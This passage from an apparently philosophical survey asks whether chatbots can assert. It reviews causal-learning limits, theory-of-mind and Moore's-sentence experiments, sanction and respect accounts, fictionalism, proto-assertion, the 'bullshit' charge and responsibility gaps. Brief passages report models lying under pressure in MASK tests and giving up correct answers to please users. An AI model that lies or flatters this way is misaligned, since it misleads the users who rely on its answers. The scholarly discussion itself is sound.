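7. Therefore, language models cannot assert anything.

The opening premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain for the years 1600 to 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Prayer might have caused the rain. But the economists who studied the records think that long dry spells led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, the records support

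P(rain | prayer) > P(rain),

but they leave open whether

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain),

where "do" means that someone intervenes and makes the praying happen, whatever the weather has been. Both explanations fit the same associations, so the associations can't decide between them.

Tiehen accepts that Pearl's view of language models is controversial. One difficulty is that their training text includes reports of experiments and explicit claims about causes, as well as records of when people prayed and when it rained. It even includes the economists' explanation that drought was the common cause, which a person can learn by reading their study, without testing whether prayer brings rain. Tiehen could answer that a model learns only how the word "causes" is distributed, but that is the general doubt about learning meaning from text, and Pearl's result adds nothing to it. Post-training is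 a further difficulty, because a model whose rewards depend on the answers it generates is no longer only observing. Its output affects what happens next, which is closer to an intervention.

Tiehen acknowledges that the definition of assertion in step 6 is also open to dispute. If asserting is expressing a belief, a speaker may be able to assert without having the concept of belief. Williams and Bayne point out that children under three arguably lack the required thoughts about other people's thoughts, and that even adults often converse without them.

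Models do well on tests of theory of mind. GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of mental states (what one person knows that another believes that a third wants, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen thinks such results have a different explanation in models than in people. People can't see someone else's pain, so they have to infer it as the hidden cause of crying. In text, the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying", so a model can learn how the two words go together without inferring a hidden cause.

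An experiment with Moore's sentences gives this suggestion some support. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave twelve models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether what the speaker, Robin, said made sense. When they changed the context so that Robin was reading the first half off a worksheet, the models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. The same change in context changed acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the models' answers distinguish asserting from reading aloud.

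Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these answers came from reasoning about Robin. They asked the models how likely she was to say various things in a given state of mind, and separately which states of mind she might be in if she said them. The two sets of answers often didn't match. In one case, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes it isn't. Most of the models answered that she wouldn't say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is", but when given that sentence, they answered that she might be in this state of mind. In two of the four model families, over 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a rule they had learned about such sentences.

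This is one puzzle, and philosophers have written about it at length. Apart from Claude Haiku 5.5, the models were fairly small open-weight ones. The result shows that a correct judgement about speakers need not come from reasoning about them, though models may still reason about them in some cases.

Tiehen also predicts that a model with a theory of mind would use it constantly, to persuade, plead, threaten and deceive. If a model regularly lied in pursuit of its goals, he says, that would be much stronger evidence against his view than any test score. The MASK tests described earlier, in which models lied under pressure, provide roughly this kind of evidence, but they fall short of what he asks for because the prompts supplied the motive to lie.

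### Norms and sanctions

Accounts based on rules or commitments don't mention hidden intentions, but they do require a rule to be in force for the speaker. If that means the speaker must understand the rule or intend to follow it, the objection from norms is a version of the earlier objections, and these accounts may be no easier for a machine to satisfy. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* adopts a higher standard from Jürgen Habermas, which requires participants in communication to be able to reflect on their norms and change course accordingly. On this view, chatbots fall short because they only adapt to what users put in.

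Williams and Bayne answer that chatbots mostly behave as the norms of assertion require, so chatbots may have learned those norms implicitly. The study of Moore's sentences partly fits this. Most of the models predicted that Robin would say what she believed, even when her evidence went against it, as a belief rule would require. But a model could make that prediction about Robin without being subject to the rule itself.

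Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose a test that doesn't rely on understanding. To be capable of assertion, they argue, a system must meet two conditions:

- **Descriptive function.** Its output must have the function of describing how things are.
- **Liability to sanction.** The agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

They hold that a model with only pretraining does not meet the condition on function, because its sentences serve to continue text in a probable way, whether or not they are true. Training a model to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support, may give its sentences a descriptive function. This argument assumes that functions come from training. On the rival view that they come from how people use a system, a model with only pretraining could also meet the condition if a company used it to answer questions.

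According to Butlin and Viebahn, even post-trained models are not liable to sanction. Williams and Bayne set out what they think this requires: people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, because raters' judgements shape them in post-training. This is a generous reading, since the raters are usually not the people who later talk to the chatbot, and a user's complaint may have no effect once the conversation is over. But Butlin and Viebahn base their argument on the third requirement, that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker.

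Butlin and Viebahn defend this view with an imaginary thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their verdicts, but it doesn't seem to assert the temperature, and pressing the button doesn't seem to be a sanction. The natural explanation is that nothing is at stake for the thermometer, so the button only starts a repair. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

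An anonymous caller who reports a fire and hangs up still meets the condition, even though nobody can sanction her for the call, because the condition concerns what kind of agent she is, and she is the kind that can be sanctioned. Williams and Bayne have a better reply than this case. The thermometer also can't explain its readings, defend them, or switch between stating and pretending, and it has nothing like beliefs. Any of these differences could be why it doesn't seem to assert. If it had all these abilities, the intuition would be weaker, even if it still had no interests. The thermometer example therefore shows that responding to feedback isn't enough for assertion, but not that interests are what is missing.

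The worry about sanctions is also practical. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, observes that journalists and experts answer for their claims afterwards, through corrections, legal liability and their reputations. When a chatbot tells a citizen that a minister is corrupt, there may be nobody who clearly answers for the claim. Jülich therefore proposes that, when the stakes are high, a system should give a definite verdict only with grounds that people can check and contest, and otherwise return "Undetermined". Jülich intends the rule to apply whether or not models can assert.

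### Respect for a conversational partner

Almotahari offers the better objection that he thought was needed, one meant to show that chatbots don't pass on knowledge as speakers do. He starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. His argument runs as follows:

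1. Being a cooperative speaker requires having discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
5. Only someone who is able to speak cooperatively can pass on knowledge in that way.
6. So today's language models cannot assert anything.

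Almotahari's main argument that models are incapable of respect is indirect. If you show me respect in a joint activity and I don't return it, I am taking advantage of you. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But while I owe you an apology or an explanation if I walk away when you are in the middle of a sentence, I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot did not respect me in the first place.

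Another possible explanation for why I owe the chatbot nothing when I close the tab is that I can't wrong it. Whether I owe you something depends on how you treat me, but also on whether I can wrong you. When I walk away from you, I waste your time and perhaps hurt your feelings. Closing the tab may do neither to a chatbot, even if it gave my goal the right weight. The missing obligation shows that a chatbot lacks something people have, which could be the capacity to be wronged.

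Almotahari would reply that a state counts as respect partly because it creates an obligation. He suggests that models lack the kind of vulnerability that makes disrespect harmful, such as the ability to feel small. But his definition requires only a disposition to take account of someone's goal. A librarian whom no rudeness could hurt could still work out what each visitor wanted to know and tell them. Almotahari would need a separate argument to show that respect also requires vulnerability.

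He also gives a more direct reason, that models are indifferent to truth because the training objective rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true. That describes the pretraining objective, but post-training can reward accuracy, and the objective alone doesn't determine what a model ends up tracking.

The premise that passing on knowledge requires the ability to cooperate has a different weakness. Almotahari supports it by pointing out that if you found out a speaker didn't care about your goal, you would have less reason to take her word. You might still learn from her, but only if you had other evidence that she was reliable. Now suppose a man has never been able to care about anyone's goals. To get a shorter sentence, he tells the police where the money is. It seems obvious that he has asserted something, and that he would have lied if he had named the wrong place.

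Almotahari allows that liars can assert, because they make it *seem* as if they are cooperating. If seeming to cooperate is enough for this man, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for a chatbot. If it isn't enough, the man has asserted nothing. Almotahari could accept this, since he uses "assertion" in a technical sense that already excludes very young children and some people with mental illness. He hints that it may also exclude an airport employee who makes announcements mindlessly. His conclusion is therefore compatible with chatbots making assertions in the ordinary sense.

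Building on Dummett's comparison between truth and winning a game, he also holds that anyone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to aim at truth when asserting. An injured violinist can know how to play a sonata that she is unable to play, but she would be able to play it if her injury healed, whereas he argues that models would need to gain something they have never had. If so, it is doubtful that they understand what truth is, and therefore that they know what English sentences mean. He presents this argument as a challenge, and it is only as strong as his case that models cannot cooperate.

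### Theories centred on humans

Cappelen and Dever have a general answer to all these objections. They expect current theories of assertion to prove too narrow, because philosophers built them around features that human speakers happen to have. A more abstract theory might keep what matters about assertion and also apply to machines. They suggest, for example, that assertion might be the kind of act that maximises its audience's knowledge. Philosophers have revised other concepts in this way. Leighton likewise notes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that theories built around human speakers often seem to suit artificial systems badly.

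Williams and Bayne object that this answer is a prediction. Someone still has to work out the more abstract theory and show that it is better than the existing ones by standards both sides accept. Cappelen and Dever attempt neither. Those standards can't include how well a theory fits chatbots, because the two sides disagree about whether a theory of assertion should fit them.

The new theory could also be too abstract. Clocks increase people's knowledge too, and if the theory counted them as asserting the time, it would lose the distinction between telling and indicating. To keep that distinction, it would need a further condition, such as being answerable for a claim, which would reopen the arguments about norms.

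### What training could change

Developers can partly address several of these objections through training. Training for accuracy can give a model's sentences a descriptive function, and training on images and sound can improve its grasp of some words. Rewarding a chatbot for defending correct answers when a user merely insists they are wrong, and for giving up incorrect ones, could also make it better at keeping its commitments. Whether Almotahari's complaint about indifference to truth holds also depends on what training rewards.

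No amount of extra text would undermine Tiehen's argument, because Pearl's result limits what any number of associations can show. But the argument would not hold for every possible system. Pearl thinks engineers could get around the limit by building in causal assumptions, and data from a model's own interventions might also help.

The requirement that a system have interests is harder to meet. If having interests requires consciousness, nobody knows whether any kind of training could produce them. If it only requires caring about something, training might be enough, depending on what caring is. Developers could train a chatbot to avoid losing its users' trust, but engineers could also build a thermometer that avoids having its button pressed, so avoiding something may not be enough to count as caring. Almotahari's requirement of vulnerability raises the same problem.

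A chatbot's commitments depend partly on things outside the model. Two chatbots with identical weights could differ in their commitments if one starts afresh with every conversation, while the other keeps a public record of its claims and loses access to its tools when a claim turns out to be false. The second chatbot would face consequences for breaking a commitment. Butlin and Viebahn could still ask whether taking away its tools is a sanction or only a safety measure, which depends on whether the loss is bad for the chatbot.

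## Views on which model output falls short of assertion

A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If the chatbot cannot assert, it has not told her anything false, but she may still form the same false belief she would have got from a mistaken friend. Several philosophers have tried to describe such output without treating the chatbot as a full speaker or dismissing the sentence as noise. They disagree about whether anyone has said something false and who should correct the error.

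### Speaking for someone else

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) argues that the machine supplies the content of a sentence, while a person or company supplies its force and so takes responsibility for it. Nickel was writing about programs such as those that give route directions. Google Maps can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one has ever considered, so their content comes from the program and not from an engineer. But he thinks it would be absurd to hold the program accountable for a claim or a promise.

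Nickel compares such programs to a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. She picks the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know why she bought it has to ask Bart. In the same way, an airline can offer a seat at a certain price through an automated system. The airline might try to get out of a bad deal by arguing that the system had missed a recent price rise and so did not express the airline's intentions. Nickel expects legal and institutional rules to settle such cases.

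The proxy view also allows for a kind of insincerity. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The directions are insincere by design, even though the system has no wish to deceive anyone.

This works best when somebody has agreed in advance to stand behind the output. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses each one. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no principal, meaning someone on whose behalf it speaks. The developer has never considered the sentence about Sydney, does not believe it, and has probably warned users that answers may be wrong.

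The user doesn't assert the model's sentence either when she merely reads it as the answer to her question. If she copies it into an essay, she does assert it, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* argues that researchers remain responsible for every claim in the generated text they use.

Butlin and Viebahn raise another problem for the proxy view. Someone who reads out a script is only a conduit for another person's assertion. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her principal believes, and she needs a speaker's abilities to do so. A chatbot seems to be more than a conduit, but if it is like a spokesperson, the proxy view still faces the usual objections to chatbot assertion. The airline's system seems to fall in between, since it can choose a price and commit the airline to it without claiming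 anything about the airline's beliefs. The missing principal is therefore the more serious difficulty. Nickel allows that responsibility for a machine's speech may lie "with nobody at all", and the proxy view seems to imply this for most of what a general-purpose chatbot produces.

### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless but that users treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe. He relies on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, text on a screen can make it appropriate to imagine that someone has answered a question. Mallory attributes the pretence to the user, unlike Shanahan, who describes the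 model as playing a character.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum concluded that such programs could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory points out that if the secretary had believed she was talking to a new form of intelligent life, she should have worried about switching it off at night. More plausibly, she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and just wanted privacy.

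It may seem odd that anyone could learn geography by pretending. But some make-believe serves to convey facts about real things. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks that even using a pocket calculator involves make-believe of this kind, which one can break down as follows:

1. The user treats the marks on the screen as numerals that answer her question. If she were turning the calculator upside down to look for words, the same marks would mean something else.
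2. The marks depend systematically on the keys she pressed, and they match the result of doing the sum correctly.
3. When she takes the answer out of the game and relies on it, it is therefore likely to be true.

A chatbot's answer "Canberra" depends on its training text, which people wrote partly because of the facts about Australia. People can play the same kind of game with a Ouija board, but the pointer's movements don't depend on which city is Australia's capital, so the players learn nothing about it. The pretence only guides how the user reads the output, while the system's reliability makes knowledge possible. This fills part of the gap Hattiangadi and Schoubye left when they argued that users read an "ersatz meaning" into meaningless strings. Mallory doesn't try to say in general when a chatbot is reliable enough, because systems differ too much.

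He also explains how people can report what they learn. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on his view, because Siri says nothing. A listener who wants to know when the film starts can ignore the pretence and keep the information about the time.

Williams and Bayne object that this account treats chatbots and calculators as equally incapable of speech, when chatbots seem much closer to being speakers. Mallory anticipates this objection, arguing that chatbots are more convincing props, just as characters in current computer games are more convincing than Pac-Man but no more real. He can also accept that a chatbot's network represents the world, because he treats that as a separate question from whether its text means anything. His opponents think such internal representations help make something a speaker, and the theory of make-believe gives no independent reason to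 reject that view.

Another difficulty is that the pretence may be unnecessary. If the words in a generated sentence inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text, a user can read the sentence as English without pretending. She would only need to pretend that someone is asserting it. A person who looks up a capital city on a chatbot need not do even that, just as a passenger need not when reading a departure board. Mallory accepts that people who argue with a bot online because they think it is human are not pretending either.

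### What young children do

When a toddler who is asked what she did today answers "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may understand the word only partly, and she may have little idea of what her listener believes. Yet she is doing something much like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots do it too. (Barker's proto-assertions, mentioned earlier, are something else.)

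A proto-asserter has only some of the features typical of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. Chatbots and toddlers have different mixtures of these features. A chatbot probably has a firmer grasp of many concepts than a toddler, and can explain and defend what it has said. Williams and Bayne take no position on whether chatbots or toddlers are closer to full assertion, though they find it plausible that toddlers are.

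This approach turns most of the objections to chatbot assertion into evidence for a middle category. If a chatbot has incomplete understanding, states only somewhat like beliefs, and only partial sensitivity to sanctions, then we should expect proto-assertion. Williams and Bayne rely partly on Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments as evidence for the belief-like states. In later experiments, steering had little effect on models' answers to factual questions, which weakens that support. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one degree of belief predicts many of a model's decisions is probably better evidence.

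A system could leave the category in either direction. An answering machine is below it because it only plays back a recording. The thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints is also below it, unless it gains more of a speaker's abilities. A chatbot would move towards full assertion if it came to reason reliably about what its listeners believe, understood its words fully, and had something to lose when it was wrong. Williams and Bayne don't say how many of these changes it would need, or which matter most.

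Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. They argue that promising and betting are things one either does or doesn't do. The toddler case is a good reply when it comes to abilities, since it would be strange if a child became able to assert at one particular moment. It works less well for commitments. If the toddler had in fact been to the park, her parents might correct her, but they wouldn't think she had partly broken an obligation. A chatbot might have many of a speaker's abilities without being obliged to justify what it says to anyone.

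Williams and Bayne infer from the behaviour of chatbots that chatbots implicitly encode the norms of assertion. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, replies, in effect, that something can behave in line with a rule without following it. A planet moves in line with the law of gravity but cannot make a mistake in applying it. To show that a chatbot follows a norm, one would need evidence that it treats departures from the norm as errors. Correcting itself when challenged is some evidence that it does, but giving up right answers to please a user is evidence that it doesn't.

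### The charge of bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to the usual term "hallucination" for a model's confident falsehoods. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Language Log's post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt thinks a bullshitter necessarily tries to hide what he is up to.

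Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds, which Wyatt, in *Output first*, sets out with their general definition:

- **Bullshit** is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth.
- **Hard bullshit** is bullshit intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- **Soft bullshit** is bullshit without that intention.

A job applicant who invents facts about a company to seem well informed produces hard bullshit, while someone who makes up facts to fill a silence, without caring what anyone thinks of him, produces soft bullshit. On this account, ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and hard bullshit if ChatGPT has the relevant intention. Since the definition concerns the speaker's attitude, it applies to the true sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as much as to the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

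Hicks and colleagues argue that language models cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers made them to produce text that looks truth-apt without any such concern. Training for correctness undermines the claim about design, because developers who reward accurate answers are trying to make the output true. It may not affect the claim about concern, since a system could become accurate without caring about anything. But lack of concern isn't enough to make output bullshit, since a calculator doesn't care about arithmetic either and nobody thinks its correct sums are bullshit.

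The charge of indifference is more useful if it means that the truth makes little difference to what the system produces. It then applies to some models and answers more than others. It fits a model that guesses a stranger's birthday because training rewarded guessing, or one that drops a correct answer when the user claims to be an expert. It applies much less to a model that declines to answer when it is unsure.

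Gunkel and Coghlan made a similar objection in 2025. As Wyatt reports it, they accept that models sometimes produce bullshit, but would identify it by faults in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration or empty profundity. Models trained for correctness seem to track truth to some extent, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Human bullshitters are also capable of caring about truth, while models may not be. Calling every answer bullshit also fails to distinguish a list of five invented articles from a referee report that finds real flaws in a draft.

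Wyatt develops this into a definition. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented articles are bullshit but the referee report is not. If the user only wants to know the capital, "Sydney" is bullshit and "Canberra" is not. But the definition also counts it as bullshit when an honest geography teacher says "Sydney" by a slip of the tongue, which loses Frankfurt's distinction between carelessness about truth and simple error. Wyatt's definition also applies only to assertions. He thinks Hicks and colleagues must have assertions in mind too, since a question isn't bullshit merely because the speaker doesn't regard it as true. If so, anyone who denies that chatbots can assert needs a different definition before accusing them of bullshit.

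Other replies focus more on how people use the word "bullshit". Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, offers a guide to when it is a good idea to call bullshit on a chatbot and when it may not be. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, wants to replace a blanket moral judgement with memorable names for particular faults. But Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, considers the label an apt description of generative AI's indifference to evidence.

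### Commitments and certificates

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. If Jill says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Jack can treat her as committed to this and to what follows from it, for example that the national government sits there. He can also ask what entitles her to say it. Brandom calls keeping track of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people keep score on a model's output, but the model does not keep score on them or undertake commitments of its own. A chatbot can point out that a user has contradicted herself, but on the paper's view this would not count as scorekeeping, which requires each side to be accountable to the other.

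Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* (2026) uses Brandom's approach to shift the debate about facts away from reference. A model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions. The names in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can pick out the right country and city, though the sentence is false. A model that answers "Canberra" to one user and "Sydney" to the next is unstable, and no theory of names can fix that. Poibeau therefore focuses on assertion, commitment and accountability. These concepts explain what it takes to stand by a claim, but a speaker who has excellent reasons and answers every challenge may still be wrong.

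Someone can also claim more than her evidence supports. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes a score for the mismatch between how strongly a text states its claims and how well it supports them. If a model summarizes one small trial as "this drug works", readers may use the claim as a premise. The error then spreads, and whoever made the original claim may never have to answer for it.

Jülich's rule for high-stakes uses is meant to prevent this. It allows a system to give a verdict only with grounds that others can inspect. These grounds form a certificate, such as a set of cited records and a computation that an auditor can check. The system marks a claim as "Asserted", "Denied" or "Undetermined" by a declared standard of evidence at a given time. A system using the public record of 1926 could support the claim that Australia's Parliament met in Melbourne, but one using the record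 from the end of 1927 could not. A high probability can form part of a certificate, but it is not enough for a verdict by itself.

Jülich also argues that developers cannot avoid the verdict "Undetermined" by adjusting a confidence threshold. If a system had to return either "Asserted" or "Denied" for every claim in its declared scope, always with a sound certificate, running it would settle all of those claims. When the available evidence can't settle them all, a system with only these two verdicts must sometimes give one without a sound certificate.

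Jülich's rule would make it easier to find out why a system gave a wrong answer. But its three labels, by design, describe the public evidence for a claim rather than its truth, so a system working from a mistaken record could follow the rule and still label a false claim "Asserted". A certificate also gives people something to challenge but does not determine who must respond.

### Who answers for a false statement

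The debate about responsibility gaps predates chatbots. In 2004, Andreas Matthias imagined an elevator that learns from traffic in its building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned to do, so Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for this particular delay.

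*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a special kind of responsibility gap. If Jill tells Jack that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to Jack in particular for the truth of what she said. When a chatbot says the same, users look for someone who owes them this, and the chatbot does not seem capable of owing anything. Löhr, the paper's author, agrees that a company is responsible for an order placed through its assistant. But he imagines a future assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home and wrongly tells her that the sun is shining. The company sold her a product that needs time to learn, and it had no control over that sentence. Löhr thinks people must therefore either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't speak and that there are no words for what they do.

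Make-believe and proto-assertion are other ways to describe what chatbots do, whatever their faults. The company's excuse is also weaker than Löhr suggests. The company cannot predict each false sentence, but it can measure how often its system produces them, and it chooses whether to sell the system, what warnings to give and when to make it abstain. If a departure board shows the wrong gate, the airport owes passengers a correction, even if nobody asserted that their flight was leaving from there. A company can likewise owe its users a correction when its chatbot makes an error. Löhr is still right that this differs from what Jill owes Jack, because the company is answerable for running an unreliable service, not for having given anyone its word about Sydney.

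The lack of a responsible speaker may also affect what users should believe. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) draws on Brandom's work to argue that machines' inability to be responsible limits when their output can serve as a reason for belief. A thermometer cannot be responsible either, but its reading is a good reason to believe that it is cold, given evidence that the thermometer works. A user can have similar evidence about a chatbot's answers on capital cities, but without it she can't rely on the chatbot's word as Jack can rely on Jill's.

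The table applies these views to a general-purpose chatbot that answers a sincere question with "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Some entries are inferences, because not every author discusses all three questions.

| View | Is the sentence false? | Has anyone said something false? | Who is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel's proxy view | Yes | The company, if it stands behind the output; otherwise nobody | The company or nobody, on the same condition |
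| Mallory's fictionalism | Not literally, but it is false as the user reads it | Only within the make-believe | Not settled; anyone who repeats the claim as fact answers for doing so |
| Williams and Bayne's proto-assertion | Yes | The chatbot, but not in the full sense | Not settled; users can correct the chatbot, but it is not fully answerable |
| Hicks and colleagues' bullshit charge | Yes, though a true answer would be bullshit too | The chatbot, if bullshitting requires asserting | Not settled |
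| The commitment view in *Asymmetric Communication* | Yes | Nobody, until a person adopts the claim | Whoever adopts it |
| Jülich's certificate rule | Yes, and a system with accurate records should not assert it | Not settled | Not settled, though people can contest the certificate |
| Löhr's broader notion of responsibility | Yes | The chatbot | The chatbot |
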